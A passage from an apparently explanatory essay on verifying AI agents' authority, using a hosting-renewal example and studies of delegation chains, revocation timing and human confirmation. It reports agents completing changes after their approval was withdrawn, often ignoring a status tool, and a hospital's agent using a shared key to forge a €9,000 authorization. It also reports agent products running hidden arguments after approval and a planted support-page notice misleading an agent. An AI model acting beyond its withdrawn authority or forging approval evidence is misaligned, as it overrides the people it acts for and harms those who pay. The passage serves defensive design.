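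A poorly designed verifier might check separately whether a live approval exists and whether the director's approval covers version 8. Another approval passes the first test and the director's passes the second, so the verifier allows a renewal under terms that no live approval covers. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls this evidence pooling. It proposes labeling every piece of evidence with the approval it belongs to and requiring at least one approval to pass all the tests by itself.

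*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* tested a similar idea on a chain of agents handling a medical reimbursement. A request passed from a patient's agent to a hospital's agent and then to an insurer's. The insurer's agent checked that:

- the agent that signed the request was the one named as the caller
- the request and the chain of delegation both ended with the insurer
- the amount, beneficiary, treatment and permitted action matched a hash in the authorization evidence
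- nobody had used the request or the authorization before

The prototype rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including altered amounts, redirected requests and replays. It also accepted all 400 legitimate requests in a repeated test. The checks took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, excluding network time.

In the attack that succeeded, the researchers gave one step in the chain the additional permission to approve reimbursements. The software checked who was in the chain but did not compare each agent's permissions with those of the agent before it. The test covered one component, and an outsider would need the key to the authorization evidence to carry out the attack on the whole system. Muruaga's rule that permissions can only shrink along a chain would close this gap.

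A separate experiment exposed a more serious weakness in protecting the authorization evidence with a single key shared by the agents. The hospital's agent used that key to raise the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000 and produce new evidence, which passed every check. Because any agent with the key could have produced this evidence, it did not prove that the patient's agent had approved €9,000.

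To prevent this, the patient's agent could sign the original limit with its own private key, and every later agent could pass that signature on unchanged. Similarly, if the company's renewal request reached the provider through a reseller's agent, the provider would need to see the company's own signature on the $5,000 limit.

### When the company withdraws the grant after the check

A correct verdict can also become wrong before the provider acts on it. Suppose the verifier allows the renewal at 10:00:00, the company withdraws the grant at 10:00:02, and the provider's system completes the order at 10:00:03. The interval can grow to several minutes if the agent reads an approval and then plans before it acts.

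Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice such changes. He gave five models 18 tasks and told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, he withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. In some runs the agent received no signal, in some it received a notice, and in others it had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows in how many of 36 runs the agent completed an unauthorized change. The totals for Claude Fable 5 are smaller because its supplier's safety filter blocked some runs.

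| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The results in the first column are not entirely due to the models, since without a signal they had no way to discover 22 of the 36 changes. The last column is more worrying because most of the models often did not use the status tool. It greatly helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of its 36 runs. A provider therefore can't rely on the company's agent to detect that its own authority has ended.

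The provider's system can instead recheck the grant and commit the order in a single step that nothing can interrupt. This is fairly simple when one organization keeps both the grants and the orders. But in the hosting example, the verifier keeps the grants and the provider keeps the orders, so Santos-Grueiro would have the verifier issue a reservation for that exact renewal, which can be used only once and soon expires.

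A reservation shortens the dangerous interval but does not remove it, because the reservation remains valid even if the company withdraws the grant. When the provider uses a reservation, it can be as old as its lifetime plus twice the largest clock error. If it lasts 30 seconds and both clocks are accurate to half a second, the provider might act on authority that the company withdrew as much as 31 seconds earlier. That delay is probably acceptable for a hosting contract.

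*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a method that rechecks the policy, the evidence and the data as well as the authority, and prevents changes to them until the system has saved the result. They tested a prototype on 28 sequences of events, 100 times each. When somebody revoked an approval before the action, an ordinary database let the action through in all 100 runs. The prototype stopped it every time, and its checks added an average of 3.22 milliseconds.

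The prototype has two modes. The strict mode rejects an action if anything the action depended on has changed, so it would reject the renewal if the price rose from $4,200 to $4,210. The compatible mode checks whether the action is still acceptable under the new facts, so it would allow $4,210 under a $5,000 limit. When changes affected 20% of actions, the strict mode completed 80.1% of all actions and the compatible mode completed 92.8%.

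One published result appears to be wrong. An agent wants to order 60 units when the company's exposure is 20 and its cap is 100. The exposure then rises to 45 and the cap falls to 80. He and Yu report that the compatible mode correctly allowed the order because 60 + 45 ≤ 80, but 60 + 45 is 105. Either the paper's numbers are misprinted or the recheck approved an order that would put the company 25 units over its cap. The claim that the prototype allowed no invalid actions therefore needs an independent check.

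Rechecking would not have kept the provider from renewing the old server, because the grant, the price and the policy had not changed. Only the agent's reason for the request was false. He and Yu acknowledge that their method does not establish that the inputs are true or generally prevent attacks through planted text.

### What the company intended

Even with complete and current evidence, a verifier cannot establish what the company intended. A grant to "renew contracts up to $5,000" covers the old server's contract, although nobody at the company wanted to keep the server. A more detailed grant would prevent some of these cases, but the company cannot foresee all of them. Zhao likewise treats what an approver understood or intended as impossible to establish from any set of records.

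The provider also has to consider that the company might be lying, since a company that wanted the renewal but regrets the cost will make the same complaint as one that never wanted it. If the provider cancelled every order that a customer later called unintended, the grant would give the provider very little protection. The provider therefore has good reason to hold the company to the written terms, even though this will sometimes be unfair.

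Asking a person to confirm the order is the most direct way to learn what the company wants. The finance director may know about the plan to shut down the server, information the verifiers lack. But her confirmation has to cover the exact order, as in *Agent Authenticator*.

She also has to see what the system will do. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about three agent products, OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code, all for flaws the vendors had since fixed. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover the action the product carried out, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. In some cases, the user approved a command on the screen and the product ran it with hidden arguments or ran a different program. The provider should therefore generate the confirmation message from the order it is about to execute, not from the agent's description.

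Even an accurate message, such as "Renew server 14 for one year at $4,200", will alert the director only if she remembers that server 14 is the old one. If she asks the agent why the renewal is necessary, it may repeat the false notice from the support page.

Whether confirmation is worth the trouble depends on how carefully she reads. Suppose 1% of renewal requests are unwanted, each would cost the company $4,200, and she catches half of them. Each confirmation then saves an average of

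0.01 × 0.5 × $4,200 = $21.

If each confirmation takes two minutes of her time at $120 an hour, it costs $4 and is clearly worthwhile. If she receives so many requests that she catches only 5% of the unwanted ones, the saving falls to $2.10, which is less than the cost, and the company would be better off without the confirmation. For the same reason, it is better to ask her about a few large or irreversible actions than about every small one.

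The provider could also let the company object afterwards to actions that the provider can reverse. It might email the director when the agent renews a contract and let her cancel within 48 hours. The provider would risk about $23 of hosting, and she would have time to ask a colleague about server 14. The email should go to an inbox that the agent cannot read or reply from, since otherwise the agent might confirm its own mistake.
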